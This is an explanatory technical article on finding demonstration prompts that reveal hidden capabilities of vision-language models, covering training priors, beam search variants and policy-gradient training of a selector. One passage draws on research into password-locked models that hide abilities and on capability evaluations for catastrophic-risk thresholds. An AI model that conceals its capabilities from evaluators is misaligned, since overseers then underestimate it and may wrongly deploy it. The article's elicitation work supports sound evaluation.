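# Eliciting Hidden Capabilities of Vision-Language Models by Searching over Demonstration Prompts

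## Hidden capabilities, demonstrations and the search problem

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. The quality of an answer depends on both the model and the prompt, which is all the input the model receives before it generates an answer. One easy way to improve a prompt is to put a few worked examples before the question, each with an image, a question about it and the correct answer. This can raise accuracy sharply without changing the model, but some examples help far more than others. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that search for good examples, both to improve answers and to better estimate what a model can do. Most of the direct evidence comes from testing open-weight models (models whose trained parameters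 anyone can download) on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image.

### A three-legged peacock

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, including a peacock with three. When the prompt held only the peacock picture and the question "How many legs does this animal have?", a vision-language model's answer was 2. When the prompt first showed other animals with their correct leg counts, the answer changed to 3.

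Wang and colleagues attribute the error to a training prior, a regularity learned in training that can override what an image shows. Birds have two legs in nearly all the pictures and text the model was trained on, so it can answer "2" from the word "peacock" without counting.

The same result held across five tasks: leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. For Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the study, sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that contradict the usual pattern and by only 2.9 points on pictures that follow it. This gap suggests that the demonstrations did more than show the model the answer format. The scoring program marked any answer without curly brackets as wrong, but learning the format should have raised accuracy on both kinds of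 picture about equally. Ordinary pictures left less room for improvement, but the 32-billion-parameter version of the model started at 86.9% on them and still gained nothing.

Vo and colleagues, whose animal pictures were the starting point for the leg-counting task, had earlier found little benefit from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few demonstrations and too little variety in the answers, which is plausible, though this is their interpretation of another group's null result. Wang's group chose its own demonstrations at random rather than by search. For each task and number of examples, they drew ten sets, balanced so that every answer appeared about equally often, and averaged the results, which gives the kind of baseline a search algorithm has to beat.

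### What goes into the prompt

The query is the image and question that the model must answer. A demonstration is a worked example (image, question, answer) placed before the query, and a demonstration set is the ordered group of demonstrations in one prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations. In the peacock experiments, a short general instruction came first, then the demonstrations, then the query without its answer.

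*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that could serve as a demonstration: a photograph of a teddy bear, the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" and the answer "Teddy Roosevelt". Like this one, every question in the benchmark requires knowledge that the picture doesn't provide.

In-context learning is the change in a model's behaviour that such examples cause, with no change to its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Wang and colleagues describe it as a shift between different routes to an answer. Write $q$ for the query, $E$ for the demonstration set, $A$ for an answer and $s$ for a route. Then

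$$p(A \mid q, E) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid q, s)\; p(s \mid q, E).$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer if the model follows route $s$. The second is the probability that it follows that route, given the demonstrations. One route for the peacock is to recognise the animal and recall how many legs it normally has. Another is to find the legs in the picture and count them. A zero-shot prompt leaves most of the probability on recall, and demonstrations move some of it to counting.

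The formula describes behaviour, and nobody has identified these routes as separate parts of the network. But it suggests that a good demonstration has an answer that fits only counting, such as a five-legged dog with the answer 5. A two-legged parrot with the answer 2 fits both routes, so it barely distinguishes them.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

An evaluator who stopped at the zero-shot prompt and concluded that the model cannot count legs would have confused exhibiting a capability with possessing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines both terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability.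 In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but they do not know that prompt.

That definition covers prompts only. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any ability that ordinary prompting does not show but that some other input or intervention brings out without teaching it. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. At some points in training,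 the ordinary input failed to produce a small blue circle, but directly changing the network's internal representations succeeded. Park and colleagues borrow the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. A bilingual person who speaks only one language all day is still competent in the other. Their evidence comes from toy images and a different kind of model, so it supports the concept more than any claim about vision-language models.

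The trouble with a failed test is then a matter of simple arithmetic. Let $R$ be all the reasonable prompts for a task and $T$ the handful that an evaluator tried. Since $T$ is part of $R$,

$$\max_{p \in T} \text{accuracy}(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in R} \text{accuracy}(p).$$

Apart from luck in small samples, the best score found is a lower bound on the model's ability. More searching can raise this bound, but failed searches can't establish an upper bound, because the next prompt might work. This is why Greenblatt and colleagues call it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that security measures must go beyond the abilities that testers have demonstrated, and that nobody can be certain how far beyond.

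The gap between a model's measured floor and its true ability matters most when test results inform decisions. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which further precautions apply. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, covers the tests developers use to determine whether a model has reached such a threshold, and lists proper elicitation among the conditions for a valid finding. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, also includes elicitation experiments in its procedure for automated tests. Greenblatt and colleagues believe that underestimating a model's ability at this stage could lead to a catastrophic decision to deploy it.

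A milder version of the problem occurs in academic papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited as a claim about one testing configuration. It also cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation method affected results on some agentic tasks (tasks where a model takes actions over many steps) much more than changing the model version did.

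### The search problem stated formally

If prompts differ this much, the obvious step is to look for a good one systematically. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning*, set the problem up as follows. There is a candidate pool $D$ of labelled examples. Each example is a triple $d_i = (t_i, I_i, y_i)$ of question text, image and answer. For a query with text $t_q$ and image $I_q$, the task is to pick a set of $m$ demonstrations,

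$$E = \{d_1, d_2, \dots, d_m\} \subset D,$$

and string them together with the query into one prompt,

$$P(t_q, E) = t_1\, y_1\; t_2\, y_2 \;\dots\; t_m\, y_m\; t_q,$$

which goes to the model along with all the images. The notation $E$ is that of a plain set, but the prompt has an order, so the same two examples can make two different prompts.

Let $F$ be the vision-language model, $y$ the correct answer to the query, and $\xi$ a scoring rule that compares the model's output with $y$. In slightly simplified notation, with $\pi$ for the rule that maps a query to a demonstration set, the objective is

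$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(t_q, I_q, y)}\Big[\, \xi\big(F(P(t_q, E), I_q, I_1, \dots, I_m),\; y\big) \Big], \qquad E = \pi(t_q, I_q).$$

If $\xi$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the expectation is just the share of queries that the model gets right.

The search optimises a rule that chooses demonstrations for each query, rather than a single set for all queries, because examples that help with a question about a teddy bear may be useless for one about a tennis match. The correct answer $y$ appears only in the score, so we can try many sets on labelled training queries and see which succeed, but the rule must choose a set for a new query without knowing the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that human annotators cannot label the best combination of demonstrations, so ordinary supervised learning has no target labels. The only way to learn which sets work is to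 run the model and check its output.

### How large the search space is

Marino and colleagues ended up with 9,009 training questions and 5,046 test questions after filtering. (Papers often write the name of the benchmark without its hyphen, as OKVQA.) Chen and colleagues use this benchmark among others and settle on $m = 2$. If all 9,009 training questions are available as demonstrations, the number of ordered pairs is

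$$9{,}009 \times 9{,}008 = 81{,}153{,}072.$$

Trying every ordered pair for one query would take a little over two and a half years at one model call per second. Doing the same for every test question would need about 409 billion calls. Ignoring order would only halve these numbers. With a third demonstration, there are roughly 731 billion ordered triples per query.

An early result suggests that demonstrations differ widely in how well they work, which makes the size of the search space a problem because not just any pair will do. In *What Makes Good Examples for Visual In-Context Learning?*, Zhang, Zhou and Liu (2023) tried 50 different examples with each of 30 random query images. The task was to mark the pixels that belong to the main object, and the score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of the total area they cover. The gap between the best and worst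 examples could exceed 70 percentage points. With a bad example, the model marked a white pillar instead of a cat.

Their model was an image-inpainting network, which fills in missing patches of a picture and takes no written question, so the size of the gap does not carry over to vision-language models, although the research question did. Zhang and colleagues also showed that automatically choosing the example most similar to the query raised average overlap from 27.56% for random examples to 33.56%. Choosing examples with a feature extractor trained for the purpose raised it to 35.56%.

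### Simple rules for choosing demonstrations

Most practical systems choose demonstrations by a fixed rule instead of searching for them. The simplest rule is to write a few demonstrations once and use them for every query. The first work on in-context learning with language models did this. It takes little compute and is stable, but one set has to cover every kind of question. Drawing a new set at random from the pool serves mainly as a baseline.

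Embedding similarity is the most common method that looks at the query. A pretrained network turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists. The program then computes the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding $u$ and each candidate's embedding $v$,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

and takes the $m$ candidates with the highest values, the query's nearest neighbours. BM25, a formula from text search, does a similar job with words: it ranks candidates by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. It cannot look at the image at all.

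Diversity rules select demonstrations to cover different structures or answers. Some methods score a candidate higher if it is both close to the query and unlike the demonstrations already in the prompt.

These rules are hard to beat in some settings. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) found in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* that nearest neighbours remained the best choice when the model had to predict subjective ratings, such as the attractiveness of a photograph. On visual question answering, no single rule does best on every benchmark.

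### Redundancy and interaction

Similarity, BM25 and the ranking method of Zhang and colleagues score each candidate separately and keep the top few. This is fast, because a pool of 9,009 examples needs only 9,009 scores, but it finds the best set only if a set's value is determined by the individual values of its members.

To see when this fails, let $g(E)$ be the gain in the probability of a correct answer over the zero-shot prompt when the prompt includes the set of demonstrations $E$. Two demonstrations $a$ and $b$ are redundant if $g(\{a,b\})$ is hardly larger than $g(\{a\})$, and complementary if $g(\{a,b\})$ is larger than $g(\{a\}) + g(\{b\})$. Scoring $a$ and $b$ separately reveals neither effect.

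If the pool is mostly ordinary animal pictures, the three-legged peacock's two nearest neighbours would probably be normal peacocks, each with the answer 2. The second adds almost nothing to the first, and together they strengthen the prior that causes the error. A five-legged dog looks much less like the query, but pairing it with the two-legged parrot shows that the answer varies with what is in the picture.

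Lee and colleagues describe the same weakness in tasks where the output is a number, such as guessing a person's age from a face. Ages in their data run from 0 to 116, but the nearest neighbours of a face tend to be near-copies of one another, so the model learns little about the rest of the range.

Chen and colleagues describe an OK-VQA question about small instruments in the background of an indoor scene. The similarity rule retrieves other indoor scenes with people at play, and the model then answers about the prominent objects. Their trained selector, a small network that chooses examples for each query, picks demonstrations that steer the answer towards the background. They also report that, among queries their selector corrected, its demonstrations were less similar to the query than those of the similarity rule. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the similarity rule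 takes the most similar examples by construction, so any other method must choose less similar ones, and the sample contains only queries where similarity had failed. The make-up of the pairs is more telling. The selector tended to choose a dissimilar example first and a similar one second, which no ranking by similarity would produce.

It is possible to patch a one-at-a-time rule against redundancy. *TraceICL* (2026), a method for curating demonstrations, uses a formula known as maximal marginal relevance:

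$$\text{MMR}(d) = \lambda\, \tilde{I}(d) - (1-\lambda) \max_{d' \in E} \cos\big(\phi(d), \phi(d')\big).$$

Here $\tilde{I}(d)$ measures how much the model's distribution over answers shifts when $d$ is the only demonstration before the query, $\phi$ is the embedding, and $E$ holds the demonstrations chosen so far. The second term penalizes $d$ for resembling one of them, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. This takes one run of the model per candidate.

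The penalty deals with near-duplicates, but the first term still can't detect complementary pairs because it is computed from prompts with a single demonstration. A high $\tilde{I}(d)$ also means only that the answer distribution moved, and it can move towards a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Testing whether two demonstrations work well together requires putting both in the prompt, running the model and checking the answer. With 81 million pairs per query, this is feasible for only a tiny fraction of them.

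## Generating candidate sets with stochastic beam search

Chen and colleagues train a selector to choose which demonstration sets to test. Given the query and the candidate pool, it assigns a probability to every possible demonstration set. A stochastic beam search draws a few sets, the vision-language model answers the query with each, and policy-gradient updates adjust the selector's weights according to which sets worked.

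### Features for the query and the candidates

The first stage is ImageBind, a pretrained network that maps images, text and other kinds of data into one shared embedding space. It produces one image vector and one text vector for the query and for each candidate. According to the supplement by Chen and colleagues, a candidate's text includes its answer, while the query's text has only the question. The selector can therefore use the candidates' answers, which would matter in a task like leg counting, where a good set shows varied answers.

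These vectors alone would support only the similarity rule. Before the next stage, the selector adds two kinds of learned vectors to them. One marks whether a feature came from text or an image. The other is shared by each candidate's image and text, which lets the network pair them.

The whole collection then goes through the fusion encoder $f_f$, a transformer (a network that updates each vector in a sequence using information from all the others):

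$$M = f_f\big([\,f_{t_q},\ f_{I_q},\ f_{t_1},\ f_{I_1},\ f_{t_2},\ f_{I_2},\ \dots]\big).$$

Each candidate's representation in the output $M$ depends on the query and the rest of the pool. The selector uses six-layer transformers with eight attention heads, so it is far smaller than the vision-language model.

### Choosing one demonstration at a time

A second transformer, the decoder $f_d$, picks the demonstrations in sequence. Given $M$ and the demonstrations $E$ chosen so far, it outputs a vector $h = f_d(M, E)$. Candidate $i$ then gets the score

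$$s_i = \alpha_t \cos(h, f_{t_i}) + \alpha_I \cos(h, f_{I_i}),$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_I$ set the weight of text and image. This is the same cosine as in the similarity rule, but the comparison is no longer with the query. It is with $h$, which works as a description of what the next demonstration should look like, and training can move $h$ far away from the query if dissimilar examples turn out to help.

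The vector also changes after every pick. If the two-legged parrot is already in the set, the decoder can output a new $h$ that lies closer to animals with other answers. A model that generates a sequence by conditioning each item on the earlier ones is called autoregressive, and the probability of a whole set is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(E \mid t_q, I_q) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} p(d_k \mid d_1, \dots, d_{k-1}, t_q, I_q).$$

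Here $\theta$ stands for the selector's weights. The individual probabilities come from a softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1:

$$p(d_i \mid E, t_q, I_q) = \frac{\exp(s_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j / T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the selector favours high scores.

### Ordinary beam search

Beam search is the standard way to find likely sequences under such a model. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) describes it as a breadth-first search of limited width. The algorithm starts with the empty sequence and extends it by every possible item. It keeps only the $k$ most probable results, where $k$ is the beam width, and repeats both steps until the sequences are complete.

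Take a pool of four candidates, A to D, with two demonstrations per set and a beam width of 2. Suppose the selector gives these probabilities:

| First demonstration | Probability | Best continuation | Probability of continuation | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | B | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | A | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | D | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.1 | any | 1/3 | 0.03 |

Beam search keeps A and B after the first step and discards C, which ranks third by itself. It then returns A-then-B (probability 0.16) and B-then-A (0.15). It misses the most likely ordered pair, C-then-D (0.18), because that pair starts with C.

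The two surviving pairs are also the same two demonstrations in opposite orders. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the pairs their trained selector had chosen, the OK-VQA score went from 64.66 to 64.69. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, but keeping the second pair in this beam would give almost no benefit on average.

Beam search is also deterministic, which is a bigger problem for training a selector. The same selector and query always produce the same sets, so the vision-language model would not receive C-then-D until changes in the weights happened to lift C into the top two. The 0.18 is the selector's own probability and doesn't yet measure whether the pair leads to a correct answer. The weights are random at the start of training, so the sets the selector ranks highest are random too. Chen and colleagues reject ordinary beam search for this reason.

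### Drawing from the normalised scores

Their replacement changes only how the beam is filled:

1. Start with the empty set and a score of 1.
2. Extend every set in the beam by every candidate, and multiply its score by the probability of that candidate.
3. Divide each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.
4. Draw the new beam at random with these probabilities, and go back to step 2 until each set has $m$ demonstrations.

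High scores still help, but a low score no longer rules a candidate out. The supplement by Chen and colleagues includes a short code listing in which each place in the beam gets its own independent random draw. That is sampling with replacement: the same item can come up twice. In the example, C fails to come up in one draw with probability 0.8, so two draws keep it with probability

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36.$$

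C-then-D must still be drawn in the second step. If the beam holds A and C, the scores of all their extensions add up to 0.6, so C-then-D has a normalised score of 0.18/0.6 = 0.3. Two draws then include it with probability 0.51. Averaged over all possible beams from the first step, C-then-D reaches the final beam in about 23% of runs.

That is much better than never, but worse than the simpler procedure of drawing two complete pairs straight from the selector with no beam, which would find C-then-D with probability $1 - 0.82^2$, or about 33%. Kool and colleagues attribute this loss to sampling afresh at every step, because an unlikely partial sequence then has to be selected again each time. C's low probability of 0.2 counts once in the first draw and again in the second, where it is part of the product 0.18. With two demonstrations this repeated counting happens only once, but longer sets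 would compound the loss.

Duplicates are also wasteful. In the example, the two first-step draws pick the same candidate 30% of the time. Kool and colleagues point out that repeated samples are uninformative, and here each one could require a full run of a vision-language model. Identical sets also provide no comparison for the weight update. Duplicates will be rare while the selector spreads its probability over thousands of candidates, but more common as it concentrates that probability on a few.

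### Sampling without replacement

It is possible to avoid both problems with a piece of probability theory called the Gumbel-top-$k$ trick. For each item $i$ with probability $p_i$, draw a number $U_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$G_i = \log p_i - \log(-\log U_i).$$

The second term is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The item with the largest $G_i$ is an exact sample from the original probabilities. The items with the $k$ largest values are an exact sample without replacement, equivalent to drawing an item, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities and drawing again until $k$ items are chosen.

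If the random numbers for A to D are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the perturbed values are −1.10, −0.84, −0.11 and −2.22, so the sample is C and then B. Over many repetitions, C appears in 44% of two-item samples, compared with 36% when drawing with replacement.

Applying the trick to whole sequences looks impossible at first, since it seems to need a noisy value for each of the 81 million pairs. The contribution of Kool and colleagues was a way around this. They define the noisy value of a partial sequence as the largest noisy value among all its completions. This maximum is itself a Gumbel variable, centred on the log-probability of the partial sequence, so the algorithm can draw it directly without listing the completions. It then works down the tree. When it extends a partial sequence $S$, it draws a fresh value $G_{S'}$ for each child $S'$, calls the largest of them $Z$, and adjusts them all:

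$$\tilde{G}_{S'} = -\log\big(e^{-G_S} - e^{-Z} + e^{-G_{S'}}\big).$$

After the adjustment, the largest child value equals the parent's value $G_S$, so if C draws a high value, one of its continuations has that same value. Keeping the top $k$ at each level is enough to find the top $k$ complete sequences, and the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to $k$ and the sequence length.

This algorithm is also called stochastic beam search, but it is not the one Chen and colleagues use. The next table compares the methods on the example, assuming the unlisted probability after each first choice is split evenly among the remaining candidates.

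| Method, with two places or draws | Keeps C at the first step | Ends with C-then-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh draws at each step, with replacement | 36% | 23% |
| Fresh draws at each step, without replacement | 44% | 28% |
| Two complete pairs drawn independently | 36% | 33% |
| Kool and colleagues' algorithm | 44% | 35% |

Most of the improvement over fresh draws comes from candidates not having to be selected twice, and banning duplicates adds a little more. On a standard English-to-French translation test, Kool and colleagues found that their method matched the translation quality of an existing diversity-promoting beam search while producing considerably more varied translations. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) builds on the same algorithm for a different class of search problems. Whether the algorithm would improve demonstration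 search is an open question, because Chen and colleagues compare their sampler only with a version without the sampler.

### What the published description leaves open

The paper is inconsistent about the beam width, which affects how the search behaves and how much compute it needs. In the main text, Chen and colleagues set the beam width to 9 and compare $c = 4$ demonstration sets for each query, but in the supplement's pseudocode, $c$ is the beam width. Perhaps the search keeps nine partial sets and runs the vision-language model on four of the finished ones, or perhaps one of the numbers is out of date. If all 9,009 OK-VQA training questions serve as queries in each of the ten training passes, four sets per query mean about 360,000 runs of the vision-language model, and nine mean about 811,000. Either way, the selector gets at most 90 results for each query, out of 81 million possible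 pairs.

They also do not state whether a simpler method first narrows the pool to a shortlist. With the full OK-VQA pool, the fusion encoder would have to process 18,020 vectors at once, and each attention head in each layer would compute about 325 million pairwise weights. This is a lot of computation, but the eight data-centre GPUs they used could perhaps handle it.

The softmax gives a stronger reason to suspect a shortlist. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so if $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_I$ add up to 1 (their values are not in the paper), no candidate can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as any other at temperature 1. In a pool of 9,009, a candidate with the highest possible score would get a probability of only about 0.08%, even if all the others had the lowest. The search would be little better than picking pairs at random, even after training. A shortlist of a few dozen candidates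 or much larger weights would avoid this.

We can't settle these questions from the code listing because it is a sketch. It rescales the probabilities with PyTorch's `normalize` function, which by default divides by the square root of the sum of squares, whereas the pseudocode divides by the sum. If run as written on the example, it would draw A 73% of the time, B 27%, and C and D never. This is presumably a mistake in the listing, since a search that could never reach the later candidates in its list would explore very little.

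For MMStar, another of the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues use the training set as the candidate pool for both training and validation queries. They also do not mention removing a training query from its own pool. A prompt that included the query as a demonstration would contain the correct answer, and the selector could earn reward for choosing that prompt.

### What the ablations show

To measure how much each component contributes, Chen and colleagues trained reduced versions of the selector and tested them on OK-VQA with the open-weight model Qwen-VL. The full method scored 64.7 out of 100 on VQAScore, the benchmark's accuracy measure. Removing stochastic beam search lowered the score to 63.3, as did keeping the search but having the selector pick each demonstration independently instead of autoregressively.

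The second result is more interesting because it tests the claim that demonstrations interact. The independent version used the same features, rewards and kind of search, and scored 1.4 points lower. This supports choosing demonstrations as a set, but the benefit here is limited. Random demonstrations scored 61.1, so the independent selector still kept more than half of the gain over random choice.

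The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 1.4-point difference. On 5,046 questions, the standard error of a single score near 64 is at most about 0.7 points, and comparing two versions on the same questions usually reduces the noise. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because random draws affect everything the selector learns, and each version has one reported score with no spread over repeated runs. It is also unclear what replaced stochastic beam search in the version without it, and greedy choice would be quite a different comparison from ordinary beam search.

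In the supplement, Chen and colleagues vary the beam width between 2 and 10 and find that the score varies by roughly one point, first falling and then rising. They attribute the dip to unstable exploration at small widths and the later rise to a search that covers more possibilities. They may be right, but the dip could equally be noise. If the beam width is also the number of sets tested per query, the wider searches also provided more feedback to learn from, and the improvement might have little to do with the search itself.

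The effect of temperature is easier to predict. Very low values make the sampler nearly greedy, and very high values make its choices nearly independent of the selector. In the example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers C's chance of surviving the first step from 36% to 25%, while doubling it to 2 raises the chance to 41%. As expected, the OK-VQA score rises with temperature and then falls. Chen and colleagues settle on 1 and recommend adjusting the temperature for each task.

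As the number of demonstrations grows, accuracy follows a similar curve, improving at first and then declining somewhat. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger sets make the learning problem harder, and they choose two demonstrations partly to keep prompts short. Their explanation is plausible because the search space grows enormously with a third demonstration while the number of trials stays the same. The decline may therefore come more from the search failing to find good sets than from any harm done by longer prompts. Wang and colleagues did see large gains from sixteen randomly chosen demonstrations, although with much newer models and different tasks. Testing random sets of the same sizes on Qwen-VL would help separate the two explanations.

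All of these settings also seem to have been chosen on the same OK-VQA questions used for the headline score. Picking the best of several temperatures, widths and set sizes on the test questions will raise the reported score a little.

### Beam search with feedback at every step

Beam search can also write a prompt from scratch. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, use it to find ordinary-sounding prompts that make an image generator produce mostly men, mostly women, or mostly people of one race. A language model with instructions not to mention the attribute proposes the next token (a word or piece of a word). The search scores each partial prompt $s$ by

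$$J(s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log \Big( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{attribute} \mid s, \text{noise}_i) \Big).$$

The first term is the language model's probability for the text, which keeps the prompt natural. The second comes from a classifier that uses the image generator's internal activations to estimate how likely the attribute is to appear, averaged over $K$ random starting points. Plain beam search would return the same prompt every time, so Plitsis and colleagues add sampling. They draw the first token from the language model's full distribution and later candidates from an enlarged beam.

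On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight image generator, prompts from the language model alone produced women in 27% of images. Asking the language model for subtly biased prompts raised this to 46%, and the guided search raised it to 66%. These figures exclude prompts that revealed the gender, which made up 16% of those the guided search found. On the newer Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, asking for biased prompts worked better than the search, though Plitsis and colleagues ran those tests with $K = 1$ to save computation.

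The bias search differs from the demonstration search mainly in when it uses the target model. It runs part of the image generator on every partial prompt, which takes around 20,000 passes for one finished prompt, or 2.4 minutes on an H100 GPU. The demonstration search runs the vision-language model only on finished sets and uses the selector's probabilities until then.

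## Training the selector with policy gradients

After each beam search, the selector learns from the vision-language model's answers. Chen and colleagues train it with a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its own choices instead of from correct examples. The selector is called the policy in this setting.

### A reward in place of a label

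No labels exist for the best pair of demonstrations, and that pair varies by model. A pair that works for Qwen-VL may not help LLaVA, the other open-weight model in the experiments.

The datasets contain the correct answer to each training query. Chen and colleagues use this answer to compute a reward $r(E)$, which is 1 if the model's answer with $E$ in the prompt matches it and 0 otherwise.

If the three-legged peacock were a training query, a pair would get a reward of 1 if it led the model to answer "3" and 0 if the answer stayed at "2". The vision-language model's weights stay frozen. A correct answer in unexpected words might wrongly get 0, but for now we assume the reward is accurate.

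Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the score. That fails here because the selector picks whole examples and the answer is either right or wrong, so a small change in the selector's weights usually changes neither which examples it picks nor whether the answer is right. The probability of picking each set of examples does change smoothly, and a policy gradient works with those probabilities. This method needs only text output from the vision-language model, so an evaluator could in principle train a selector for a model behind an API, although Chen and colleagues ran all their models locally.

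### Deriving the gradient

For a single query, the selector's expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_E \pi_\theta(E)\, r(E).$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is the probability that a set drawn from the selector works. The reward of a given set does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_E r(E)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(E)$. This sum has 81 million terms, and each requires a run of the vision-language model. But the derivative of a logarithm gives

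$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(E) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(E)}{\pi_\theta(E)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(E) = \pi_\theta(E)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(E).$$

This is the score-function identity. Substituting it into the sum turns the gradient into an average over the selector's own choices:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_E \pi_\theta(E)\, r(E)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(E) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(E)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(E) \,\big].$$

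A handful of sets drawn from the selector now gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate may be noisy, but it is right on average.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace this method to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm and note its similarity to supervised learning. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update treats every successful set as a correct label, and failed sets contribute nothing to it.

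In the earlier pool of four candidates, the selector picks A, B, C and D first with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the gradient of $\log p(C)$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for C's score, and −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 for the scores of A, B and D. If the selector picks C and the resulting set works, the update raises C's score and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. In the real selector these scores come from shared weights, so a success on one query also changes the choices for other queries.

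The log-probability of a set is the sum of the log-probabilities of its individual picks, so every demonstration in a successful set gets the same credit. If the parrot and the five-legged dog succeed as a pair only because of the dog, the update still makes the selector more likely to pick either one. Over many trials, the parrot will also appear in failing pairs and lose the undeserved credit, but each query gets at most 90 trials, which limits this correction.

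### Comparing sets on the same query

Raw rewards make noisy updates. If almost every pair works for an easy query, almost every pair the search tries gets reinforced, whether or not it is better than the rest. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{E \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(E) \,\big] = b \sum_E \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(E) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

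Chen and colleagues use the mean reward of the $c$ sets tried on the same query. They then divide by the variance of those rewards to get the advantage, which measures how much better a set did than the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(E_i) - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{var}(r)}.$$

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over queries:

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \hat{A}_i \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(d_{i,k} \mid d_{i,1}, \dots, d_{i,k-1}, t_q, I_q).$$

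A positive advantage raises the probability of every pick in the set, and a negative one lowers it.

The design follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO removes the need for this network by sampling several answers to the same question, 64 in DeepSeekMath's experiments, and using their average reward as the baseline. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to a small selector and, according to their main text, four demonstration sets.

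Chen and colleagues also leave out two of GRPO's safeguards, though neither omission looks serious. The first safeguard limits how far repeated updates can move the policy. It has no effect on the first update after sampling, and their pseudocode makes only one. The second penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model. This protects the skills of a pretrained model, but the selector starts from random weights, so it has no such skills to protect.

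### Dividing by the variance

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Chen and colleagues call their step "query-wise standard normalization", which suggests they do the same, but they divide by the variance in the paper's equation and in the pseudocode in both the paper and the supplement.

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The successful set gets an advantage of $0.75/0.1875 = 4$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.1875 = -1.33$. The table compares dividing by the variance with other choices, including dividing by the mean. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play method for training reasoning models, divides by the mean to give rare successes more weight. Each cell lists the advantage of a success, then that of a failure.

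| Divide by | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 | Rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 | Rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.25, −0.75 |
| Standard deviation | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| Variance | +4.00, −1.33 | +2.00, −2.00 | +1.33, −4.00 |
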